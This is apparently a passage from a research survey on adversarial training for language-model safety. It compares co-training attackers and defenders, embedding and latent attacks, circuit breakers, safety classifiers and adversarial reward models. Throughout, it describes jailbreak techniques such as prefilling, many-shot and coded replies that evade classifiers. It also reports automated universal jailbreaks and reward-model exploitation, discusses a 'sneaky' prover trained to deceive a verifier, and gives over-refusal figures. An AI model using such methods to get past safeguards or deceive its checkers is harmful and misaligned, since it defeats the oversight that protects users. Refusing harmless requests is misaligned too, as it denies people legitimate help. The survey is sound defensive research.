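*Learning to Attack and Defend* compares AdvGRPO with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, but it copies those two systems' scores from Paulus and colleagues. The two papers report different results even for the original Qwen2.5-7B. They also judge safety differently, since Paulus and colleagues use GPT-4o while *Learning to Attack and Defend* uses the classifier recommended for each benchmark. The table gives each system's before-and-after scores as its own developers measured them.

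| System | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8% → 16.1% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| AdvGame | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100% → 94.4% |
| MAGIC | 36.3% → 5.5% | 70.1% → 19.8% | 32.7% → 4.3% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

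AdvGame and AdvGRPO both finish at 4.7% on HarmBench, but AdvGame started from a much higher figure. On XSTest, both systems lost only one or two points in the share of harmless prompts they answered. AdvGRPO fell from 95.6% to 93.6%, and AdvGame from 82.4% to 81.2%. AdvGRPO's final score is higher because its original model already answered more of the prompts.

Different groups also got different results for Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues report a large improvement on DAN. Paulus and colleagues tested the published model and found no improvement, with 36.3% both before and after training. Wen and colleagues found almost none, with 32.7% before and 32.3% after. Differences between judges or model versions could explain the disagreement.

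AdvGame and MAGIC each did better than Self-RedTeam in their own developers' tests. Each team used the same judge for its own system and for Self-RedTeam. The results are reasonable evidence that AdvGame and MAGIC are safer than Self-RedTeam on these benchmarks, but they do not show which of AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO is best.

### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

Liu and colleagues compared a defender trained through self-play with one trained on a fixed set of prompts. Their comparison doesn't show whether self-play helps because the attacker adapts or because it keeps writing new prompts, which a frozen attacker can also do.

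AdvGame tests this more directly with a fixed attacker. Training against that attacker alone achieved 99% of the full system's reduction in attack success on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. The remaining difference is uncertain. On WildJailbreak it was 8.1 percentage points, and AdvGRPO's results on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across runs that differed only in random seed.

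With MAGIC, a learning attacker made the defender more helpful but less safe on WildJailbreak. This may be compatible with AdvGame's result. In both systems the attacker also learns to make harmless requests look harmful, which gives the defender practice in telling harmless requests from harmful ones. AdvGame's fixed-attacker defender may have over-refused as well, but Paulus and colleagues do not report in their main ablation table how many harmless requests it answered.

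A learning attacker therefore seems to help, but less than a reliable judge and stable training do. It might help more against attackers that adapt to the finished defender. Paulus and colleagues report results for PAIR, TAP and GCG only for versions of AdvGame with a learning attacker, so their experiments do not show whether a fixed attacker would have protected the model equally well. Training has also not come close to the equilibrium at which a defender would be safe against every prompt, since published attacks still succeed against all these defenders.

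### Keeping old attacks in play

Co-training can go round in circles if the defender forgets an old attack while learning to stop a new one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, address this with a system called Safety Self-Play. One model plays both roles, as in Self-RedTeam, but the system also stores its failures. It keeps the goals for which the attacker found no effective jailbreak and the jailbreaks that got past the defender. It replays the stored items with the highest priority,

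$$(1-\bar r)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the latest reward on the item, from 0 to 1, $n$ is how often the system has replayed it, $N$ is the number of stored items and $c=\sqrt 2$. In a store of 80 items, one with a reward of 0.2 that the system has replayed three times has a priority of about 2.3. One with a reward of 0.4 that it has never replayed has a priority of about 3.6 and so comes first, although the model did better on it. Once the reward reaches 0.5, the system deletes the item.

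Without the store, the two roles' rewards swung back and forth around 0.5, and neither role improved lastingly. With the store, both rewards tended to rise, which is possible because each role also practises on its own past failures. On Qwen2.5-7B, replaying these failures reduced the success rate of the GCG attack from 4.7% to 1.7% and that of the PAIR attack from 5.5% to 2.4%.

### One model or two

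Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when someone prompts it the right way is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also expect the two roles to interfere with each other, for example if the model's growing caution makes it refuse to write attacks. Wen and colleagues similarly object that opposing goals pull the same weights in different directions.

Neither group tested a shared-model version of its own system. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and the GRPO version of AdvGame, which has separate models and a reward that is not zero-sum. On HarmBench, attack success was 16.8% for Self-RedTeam and 14.9% for the AdvGame version. On WildJailbreak, it was 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 22.3% for the AdvGame version. Either the separate models or the different reward could account for the improvement.

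Wang and colleagues directly tested whether one model should play both attacker and defender. When they split Safety Self-Play into two models that still trained together, attack success rose in all 24 combinations of four base models and six attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG's success rate rose from 1.7% to 5.8% and TAP's from 1.4% to 6.3%. They suggest that a model playing both roles is better at exposing its own weaknesses.

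Safety Self-Play trains only on harmful goals and rewards the defender only for safety, so a lower attack success rate could come from refusing more. Wang and colleagues found that the full system refused 25.3% of safe queries on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, fewer than the other defences they tested. But they don't report this figure for the two-model version or the original model, so we can't tell whether the full system refuses more than either. The interference that Paulus and colleagues predict may be avoidable, since Liu and colleagues found that comparing outputs only within the same role let one model learn both roles.

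The objection that a shared model remains dangerous is harder to answer. When Wang and colleagues used their trained Qwen model as an attacker, it succeeded on 59% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o. The same weights can resist most jailbreaks in one role and write effective ones in the other. A company that controls the model's instructions could keep users from accessing the attacker role, but anyone who downloads the weights could use it. With two separate models, the developer can release only the defender.

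## Attacking internal activations instead of text

The attackers described so far all produce text. The language model they attack converts each token into an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these lists through dozens of layers. The numbers each layer produces are the model's activations. An attacker with access to the model can add a small change to the embeddings or activations that makes a harmful reply more likely, and the developer can train the model to reply well despite the change. Researchers usually call this continuous adversarial training when the attacker changes the embeddings, and latent adversarial training when the attacker changes a hidden layer's activations.

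### The attack and the update

Xhonneux and colleagues set out an embedding method called CAT in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $y^-$ and a safe reply $y^+$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The attacker looks for the change

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for all}\ i}\;\ln\pi\big(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta\big),$$

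where $E(x)$ stands for the request's embeddings and $\delta_i$ for the change to the $i$th token. The bound $\varepsilon$ was between 5% and 10% of the length of an average embedding. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which gives it a length of 1. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the attacker could move it to $(0.57,\,0.84)$, exactly at the limit. Probably no word has that embedding. Such a change is tiny, but the attacker can change every token at once. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, a request of 20 tokens gives it 81,920 numbers to adjust.

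The defender then minimises

$$-\ln\pi\big(y^+\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)+\ln\pi\big(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)+L_{\text{chat}},$$

which makes the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely, while the last term trains the model on ordinary conversations. One step of training works as follows:

1. The attacker computes how each number in the embeddings affects the probability of the harmful reply, and moves all of them a little in the direction that raises it.
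2. If the change to any token exceeds the bound, the attacker shrinks it back to the limit. It repeats these two steps ten times.
3. The developer holds the change fixed and updates the defender's weights to lower the loss.

This attack is the projected gradient descent that Mądry and colleagues used on images, applied to embeddings instead of pixels. The attacker raises only the probability of the harmful reply, while the defender's loss has other terms, so the objective is not quite minimax.

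The second term of that loss also has no lower bound. Cutting the harmful reply's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%. Training could therefore keep suppressing a reply the model already almost never gives. Xhonneux and colleagues set cut-off values to prevent this.

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into its early layers $f$ and its later layers $g$, and trained it to minimise

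$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Their attacker pushes the model away from the good output $y$ without steering it towards any particular bad one. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a targeted attack, which searches for the change that makes a specific harmful reply most likely. The attack is applied to four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate bound for each, and changes only the activations for the prompt.

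### Why it costs so much less

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token strings, and a token can't be changed slightly, only swapped for another. Gradients can therefore only indicate which swaps might help, and a search such as GCG has to run the model on many candidates to find out which ones do. An attacker that changes embeddings can follow the gradient directly, without this search.

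For each attack, R2D2, which trains on GCG strings, needed 2,565 forward passes through the model and 5 backward passes (to compute gradients), while CAT needed 10 of each. One CAT update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2, and Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAT was at least 299 times more efficient over a whole training run. They also found that replacing the ten small attack steps with a single large one gave similar robustness but a slightly larger loss of general ability. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) points out that searching for attacks that rewrite whole prompts also takes a lot of computation.

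Continuous training also needs no attacker model or judge, since the dataset already specifies which reply is harmful. So there is no attacker model that could suffer mode collapse in its wording or exploit a judge's mistakes. But the defender is trained only on the requests and harmful replies in that dataset.

### Why it might cover attacks that nobody has written

A prompt affects the reply only through the activations it produces. Casper and colleagues note that many activation patterns do not correspond to any real input, so an attacker who can change activations directly has more options than one who can only write prompts. A defender that resisted every change within the bound at some layer would also resist any prompt with the same effect as one of those changes, including prompts no one had thought of.

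They also argue that deeper layers represent more abstract features. A plain request for a scam email and a request for a story containing one share few words, but their activations in a middle layer might differ only slightly. If so, a small change to those activations could have the same effect as a large change to the text.

The argument fails for any prompt that moves the activations further than the bound. For example, a translation replaces every token and usually changes their number, so its embeddings are far from those of the original. The search can also miss the worst change, as it can with images.

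### Results on attacks left out of training

Casper and colleagues first tried latent training on image classifiers and tested it against 18 kinds of attack from an expanded version of the collection that Kang and colleagues built. They compared the best trade-offs each method offered between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy under attack. By this measure, latent training improved on the starting network by 68% more than training on altered pictures did. Most versions of the network trained on altered pictures became *less* robust to the 18 attacks.

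Latent training had almost no advantage on text. On Redwood Research's injury classification task, with human-written attacks, its improvement was only 1.1% larger than that of training on altered embeddings. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They warn that latent training is less predictable than ordinary adversarial training, that it depends heavily on which layer is chosen, and that there is no principled way to choose the bound.

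Xhonneux and colleagues tested three jailbreaks that they had not used in training: GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. CAT reduced the success of all three on Gemma and Zephyr models, but PAIR still succeeded often on Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same data without the embedding attack did not make it more robust, so the gain came from the attack.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined hidden-layer attacks with embedding attacks and tested six ways of getting harmful replies. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. AutoPrompt is an older token search. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The table gives attack success on Llama 3 8B.

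| Training | Plain request | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 15.1% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Refusals only | 0.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Refusals under internal attack | 0.0% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Training against internal attacks protected the model better than plain refusal training did against every text attack tested, although it had included none of those attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the true attack success rates are even lower, because their judge often counted failed attacks as successes. However, they still found jailbreak prompts by hand. On Llama 2, their method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. It used about 36 times less processor time, a smaller saving but still enough to change who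 can afford the training.

### Starting from a rewritten prompt

The 2024 methods add their changes to plain harmful requests. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, found that this left models open to readable jailbreaks, and proposed starting from a jailbreak instead. For half of the training batches, their method rewrites the request with a persuasion technique and then attacks the embeddings of the rewritten version. The set of allowed attacks becomes

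$$\{\,x'+\delta:\; x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\},$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of rewrites. The attacker can therefore make a large change in wording and a small change in the embeddings at the same time.

They tested seven attacks on 40 HarmBench requests and also counted a request as broken if any of the seven worked. This standard is harder to meet than the usual one because each attack can have a low success rate even when most requests are broken by at least one of them. The results for Llama 3 8B were as follows.

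| Training | Persuasion | PAIR | GCG | Any of the seven | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 30.0% | 70.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Latent, model released by Sheshadri and colleagues | 22.5% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Persuasion prompts only | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Both, but never combined in one attack | 10.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
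| MixAT | 0.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 0.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

Training on persuasion prompts alone protected the model against persuasion but did nothing against GCG, and training on embedding changes alone did nearly the reverse. Training on both also gave almost complete protection against PAIR, an attack not used in training. GCG remained the main weakness until the researchers added GCG strings to the training, which raised the cost of a run from about $8 to $64.

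Dékány and colleagues also trained a version on attacks prepared in advance against the original model. With this version, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to over 50%. This is stronger evidence for attacking the current defender during training than most of the co-training experiments provide.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the attacks are partly random and, with only 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. When the researchers repeated their tests on a Zephyr model trained with CAT, PAIR's success rates were 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%.

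### Which prompts the training covers

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the harmful requests in common training sets are nearly all blunt commands, and that models learn to react to that style. The R2D2 model refused both "Tell me a story" and a command to explain how to build a bomb, but complied with both when they began with "Could you please". The researchers saw the same tendency in their own models.

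In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) think this kind of gap explains why adversarially trained models can resist elaborate optimised strings but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. They separate two sources of error. The attacker may fail to find the worst change near a training prompt, or the training prompts may be a poor sample of what people could write. They argue that research has concentrated on the first error. A past-tense request is an example of the second.

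Hu and colleagues get a better sample by working backwards from harmful replies. An ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt, but a diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can start from a harmful reply and generate prompts that might have led to it. The team generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers from the model they were about to train, and then applied CAT's embedding attack to those prompts. They call the method distributional adversarial training (DAT).

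A theorem supports the idea. Suppose the distribution of generated prompts for a harmful reply is, on average, within $\tau$ of the distribution of real ones, on a distance scale from 0 to 1, and no loss exceeds $M$. Then the average worst-case loss on generated prompts is within $2M\tau$ of the average on real ones. If $M=1$ and $\tau=0.05$, the two averages differ by at most 0.1. But the theorem bounds only an average over naturally occurring prompts, and an attacker can choose an unusual prompt every time.

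The next table shows attack success on Llama 3 8B. Best-of-N makes random changes to a prompt until one works. The diffusion attack uses the same kind of prompt generation as DAT.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion attack | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
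| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT has by far the best result in the last column, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the diffusion attack, the only family in the table that it was trained on. The harmful behaviours in the test came from a different benchmark, so DAT did learn something general about diffusion-generated prompts. On GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, it was no better overall than MixAT. The other defences' failure against the diffusion attack matters more, because they had not been trained on that kind of attack. Even MixAT failed on three quarters of the requests.

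Hu and colleagues did not include past-tense rewrites or translations in this comparison, so their explanation of those failures remains a hypothesis. But their other experiments suggest that the choice of prompts matters. Raising the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. The model resisted 78% of attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts, but only 39% after training on the 16 least effective.

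### Refusing harmless requests

The main objection to these methods is that they make models refuse too much. Liu and colleagues compared their self-play system with latent training on XSTest's harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 92.4% of them. It answered 94.8% after self-play and 0.4% after latent training. Latent training made the model safer, reducing the success of DAN jailbreaks from 54.0% to 1.0%, compared with 21.3% for self-play, but a model that refuses almost all harmless requests is of little use.

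Other tests found smaller losses. The table gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that models answered.

| Tested by | Model | Before | After latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.4% | 0.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.8% | 55.2% |
| Dékány and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, released version | 98.0% | 63.6% |
| Dékány and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, retrained | 98.0% | 84.4% |
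| Dékány and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, retrained | 99.2% | 78.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 44.4% |

Hu and colleagues must have scored the test differently, since their figure for the untrained model is so much lower. But relative to the untrained model, compliance fell by about a third both in their result and in the one for the released version.

The 0.4% is therefore an outlier and may come from poor settings for that model. Liu and colleagues say the method depends heavily on a model's architecture and on details such as which layers it attacks, though they do not offer this as the reason for the low figure. The model still answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which are typically long and elaborate, so it had probably learned to refuse short questions containing alarming words.

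Sheshadri and colleagues had reported almost no over-refusal. Their Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. XSTest is harder because its prompts share both the style and the dangerous words of harmful requests.

Better tuning can make a model answer more harmless prompts, but often makes it less robust. The retrained Llama 3 model in the table answered more harmless prompts than the released one, but the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack worked rose from 40.0% to 67.5%. Dékány and colleagues found a similar tradeoff on Zephyr, where every gain in robustness noticeably reduced compliance.

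The problem also occurs outside latent training. After training with CAT, MixAT or DAT, Llama 3 8B answered fewer than half of the harmless XSTest prompts, whereas AdvGame and AdvGRPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B's answer rate by only one or two percentage points. The most likely reason is that AdvGame and AdvGRPO use an attacker that disguises harmless requests as harmful ones. The internal methods attack only harmful requests, and the ordinary conversations in their training data seldom resemble an attack. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would be an obvious remedy.

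A cheaper option is to train several times, at about $11 per run for MixAT on Zephyr, and choose the best result. Three such runs that differed only in their random seed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless prompts, but were equally robust: in each, at least one attack worked on 12.5% of requests. Developers can also scale down the weight changes after training. On Zephyr, MixAT kept most of its robustness when these changes were applied at half to full strength, with little loss of general ability.

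### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues (*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, 2024) also train a model's internal activations, but without an attacker. They train the activations on harmful text to point in a different direction from the original model's, so that harmful replies become incoherent as the model writes them. They also train the activations to stay the same on harmless text and refusals. Leaving the refusals out of this training made the model more robust but less capable. A monitor can also detect when the activations diverge and stop the reply.

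Circuit breakers cause much less over-refusal. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 93.6% of harmless XSTest prompts after circuit-breaker training, slightly more than before, and the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 67.5% to 31.2%. The method barely changed either rate on Qwen2.5-7B. Hu and colleagues point out that the method's training data include XSTest, so its XSTest score may not carry over to other harmless prompts.

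The method was also less robust than it first seemed. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to an embedding attack and broke the defended models every time. They acknowledged that the result might not transfer directly to the threat models that matter for alignment, but thought it suggested that the original robustness claims might be too high. The adaptive text attacks of Nasr and colleagues later succeeded every time too.

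## Training safety classifiers and reward models against an attacker

The methods described so far change the main model, which has to stay useful for other tasks while it learns to resist attacks. A safety classifier only has to score a message or reply for harmfulness, so each training example needs a label rather than a well-written answer. The developer can retrain the classifier without changing the main model, and can make it stricter or more lenient by changing the score at which it blocks.

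A separate classifier has drawbacks too. It uses computing time on every exchange, and its false alarms can outnumber the attacks it stops. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 95% of attacks but wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless exchanges. In a million exchanges, it blocks 95 attacks and about 1,000 harmless exchanges. The classifier also stays fixed, and an attacker with a copy can practise on it in isolation. Giving a classifier a narrow task does not guarantee robustness. The search by Nasr and colleagues got past four prompt-injection classifiers in 71% to 94% of scenarios.

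### A classifier against a text generator

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained a small classifier called DuoGuard against a generator, a language model that plays the attacker. They started with about two million labelled texts, 81% of them in English, and wanted a classifier that also worked in French, German and Spanish. Each round goes as follows:

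1. The generator takes a labelled text and writes eight new ones in a chosen language, which should keep the original label.
2. The classifier labels the new texts.
3. The developers add the texts it got wrong to the training data and retrain it from scratch.
4. The generator learns, by direct preference optimisation, to favour texts that the classifier got wrong over texts that it got right.

The generator rewrites harmless texts as well as harmful ones, so the classifier also gets practice at avoiding false alarms. The game is

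$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p_\phi}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label of the new text $\tilde x$. The last term penalises the generator $p_\phi$ for moving away from its starting version, $p_{\text{ref}}$.

In the linear game that Balcan and colleagues studied, alternating best responses could cycle. Deng and colleagues prove that theirs converge to a Nash equilibrium if $\beta$ is suitable, and the penalty is probably much of the reason. The generator's best response multiplies the starting probability of each text by $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)^{-1/\beta}$, then rescales. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, this factor is 10 when $\beta=1$ but only 1.26 when $\beta=10$. With a large $\beta$,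 the generator barely reacts to the classifier, which prevents cycling but also means that the generator does little to seek out the classifier's mistakes.

The proof assumes that the set of texts is finite and that each player can choose any probabilities and find its exact best response. Real networks only approximate such players.

The table compares DuoGuard, which has 0.5 billion parameters, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3. The F1 score is high only if a classifier catches most harmful texts and raises few false alarms.

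| Benchmark | DuoGuard, English | Llama Guard 3, English | DuoGuard, German | Llama Guard 3, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | 75.8 | 82.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | 65.9 | 78.5 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | 61.4 | 48.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | 80.8 | 70.4 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | 87.3 | 50.2 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | 60.4 | 37.8 |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 | 71.9 | 61.3 |

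DuoGuard's averages in French and Spanish were also between 71 and 74. This is a strong result for such a small model, but RTP-LX alone accounts for 7.2 points of DuoGuard's 11.5-point lead in English, and Llama Guard 3 did better on two of the six benchmarks.

The effect of the contest is harder to judge. Only 13% of the texts added after the first round were in English, so the gains in other languages may come largely from having more text in those languages. The benchmarks are also fixed collections of texts that nobody optimised against DuoGuard. They test whether it recognises harmful content in several languages, which is easier than resisting an adaptive attack.

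### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the reply as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. The attacker used to train them does not learn. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. The list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but not how to purify restricted ones. They prompted a model without safety training to write requests and replies on these topics, then translated, paraphrased and disguised the results. They also gave the model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it for new attacks.

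The aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Someone building a weapon needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues use the example of a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which gives an attacker only a 0.6% chance of getting ten in a row.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None found a jailbreak that made the model answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much for a real product.

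The updated classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. With them, Claude blocked 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of the training data, compared with 14% without them. This is good evidence that the robustness carried over to unfamiliar attacks. However, the researchers had prepared the attempts in advance, and contest participants had attacked only the prototype.

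*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack on a similar system that had a much lower refusal rate. Some attackers scattered a request across harmless-looking text. Others had the model reply in coded language that made sense only alongside the request, which the output classifier did not have access to. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the request.

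Running the classifier on all traffic took a lot of compute, so a filter that needs less compute now screens the traffic first. In the final version, this filter is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

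| System | Relative computing cost | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large, and Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of serious vulnerabilities are so small. At the separate classifiers' rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. If attempts are independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate is 12%.

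No participant found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, including the final one, which was attacked for about 1,700 hours. But experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two external classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Resistance to thousands of hours of mostly human effort also did not carry over to automated optimisation. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, reported what they believe is the first fully automated method of finding universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers. When *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested this method on three Claude models, 92% to 100% of its attacks evaded the latest deployed classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their capabilities.

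### Retraining after a new attack appears

A classifier is quick to retrain, so a developer can also accept that some new attacks will work and try to block them soon afterwards. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this takes. They collected one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at other harmful goals. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a classifier that reads the user's message, on the imitations and on harmless requests.

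Attack success fell by an average of 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on variants of those strategies that the classifier had not seen. For example, the classifier trained on requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher and then faced Morse code. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Attack success across both sets averaged about 12% without the imitations and 1.3% with them. Blocking text patterns written by a language model worked well on familiar strategies, but lost much more of its effect on the variants than the classifier did.

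Such variants are closer to the training examples than a held-out family would be, so the experiment provides little evidence about entirely new techniques. The method shortens the time for which a new technique works, but only if the developer notices the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can recognise harmful replies after the model has sent them. To find attacks, Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline, pays people who report universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets.

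Rapid response suits harms that build up over many conversations. It is a poor defence if a single reply can do serious damage, or if an attacker keeps a method private and uses it sparingly.

### Finding answers that a reward model overrates

Ordinary training can lead a chat model to exploit its reward model's mistakes. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a system that trains a language model to find such mistakes deliberately.

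The attacker needs some way to know that a high-scoring answer is actually bad. Human judgement would be slow, so it compares the target reward model's score $R_1$ with the score $R_2$ from another reward model. Its reward for an answer is

$$R_1-\lambda R_2\quad\text{if } R_1>T,$$

where $T$ is the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. An answer that falls short of $T$ always earns less than one that passes it. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and $T$ is 0. An answer that both models score at 1 earns $-9$, while one that scores 1 from the target and $-2$ from the other model earns 21. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the target likes and the other model strongly dislikes.

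The attack exposed a different flaw in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human raters confirmed that the attack had succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, so developers would probably have to harden each one separately.

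To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of these bad answers with ordinary answers to the same prompts and retrained the model to prefer the ordinary ones. After two rounds, their attacker no longer succeeded.

They then used the hardened reward model to train a chat model. This is a useful test of robustness to unseen attacks, because the chat model was trained to get high scores without the attacker's special reward. It kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a simulation where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, the best chat model was only slightly better than with the ordinary one, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later.

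Training the reward model to reject answers taken from unrelated prompts, which requires no attacker, also made later training more stable, though less so than Adv-RM. The whole process took 672 processor-hours with Adv-RM and 224 without it. Using many more than 1,000 bad answers made the results worse, probably because the answers were too similar. The attacker also misses answers that both reward models overrate, because it receives a low reward for finding them.

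### A checker facing a trained deceiver

School mathematics avoids this blind spot because the correct answers are known. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used school mathematics problems to train a small model, the verifier, to check solutions by a much larger one, the prover. In its "helpful" role, the prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that do so. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the starting model and all the earlier provers.

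The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier. This could have been a side effect of using one network for both roles, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained three separate attackers, two of them with reward rules not used in the verifier's training. One of those two tried to convince the verifier whether or not the solution was right. All three attacks generally became harder over the rounds.

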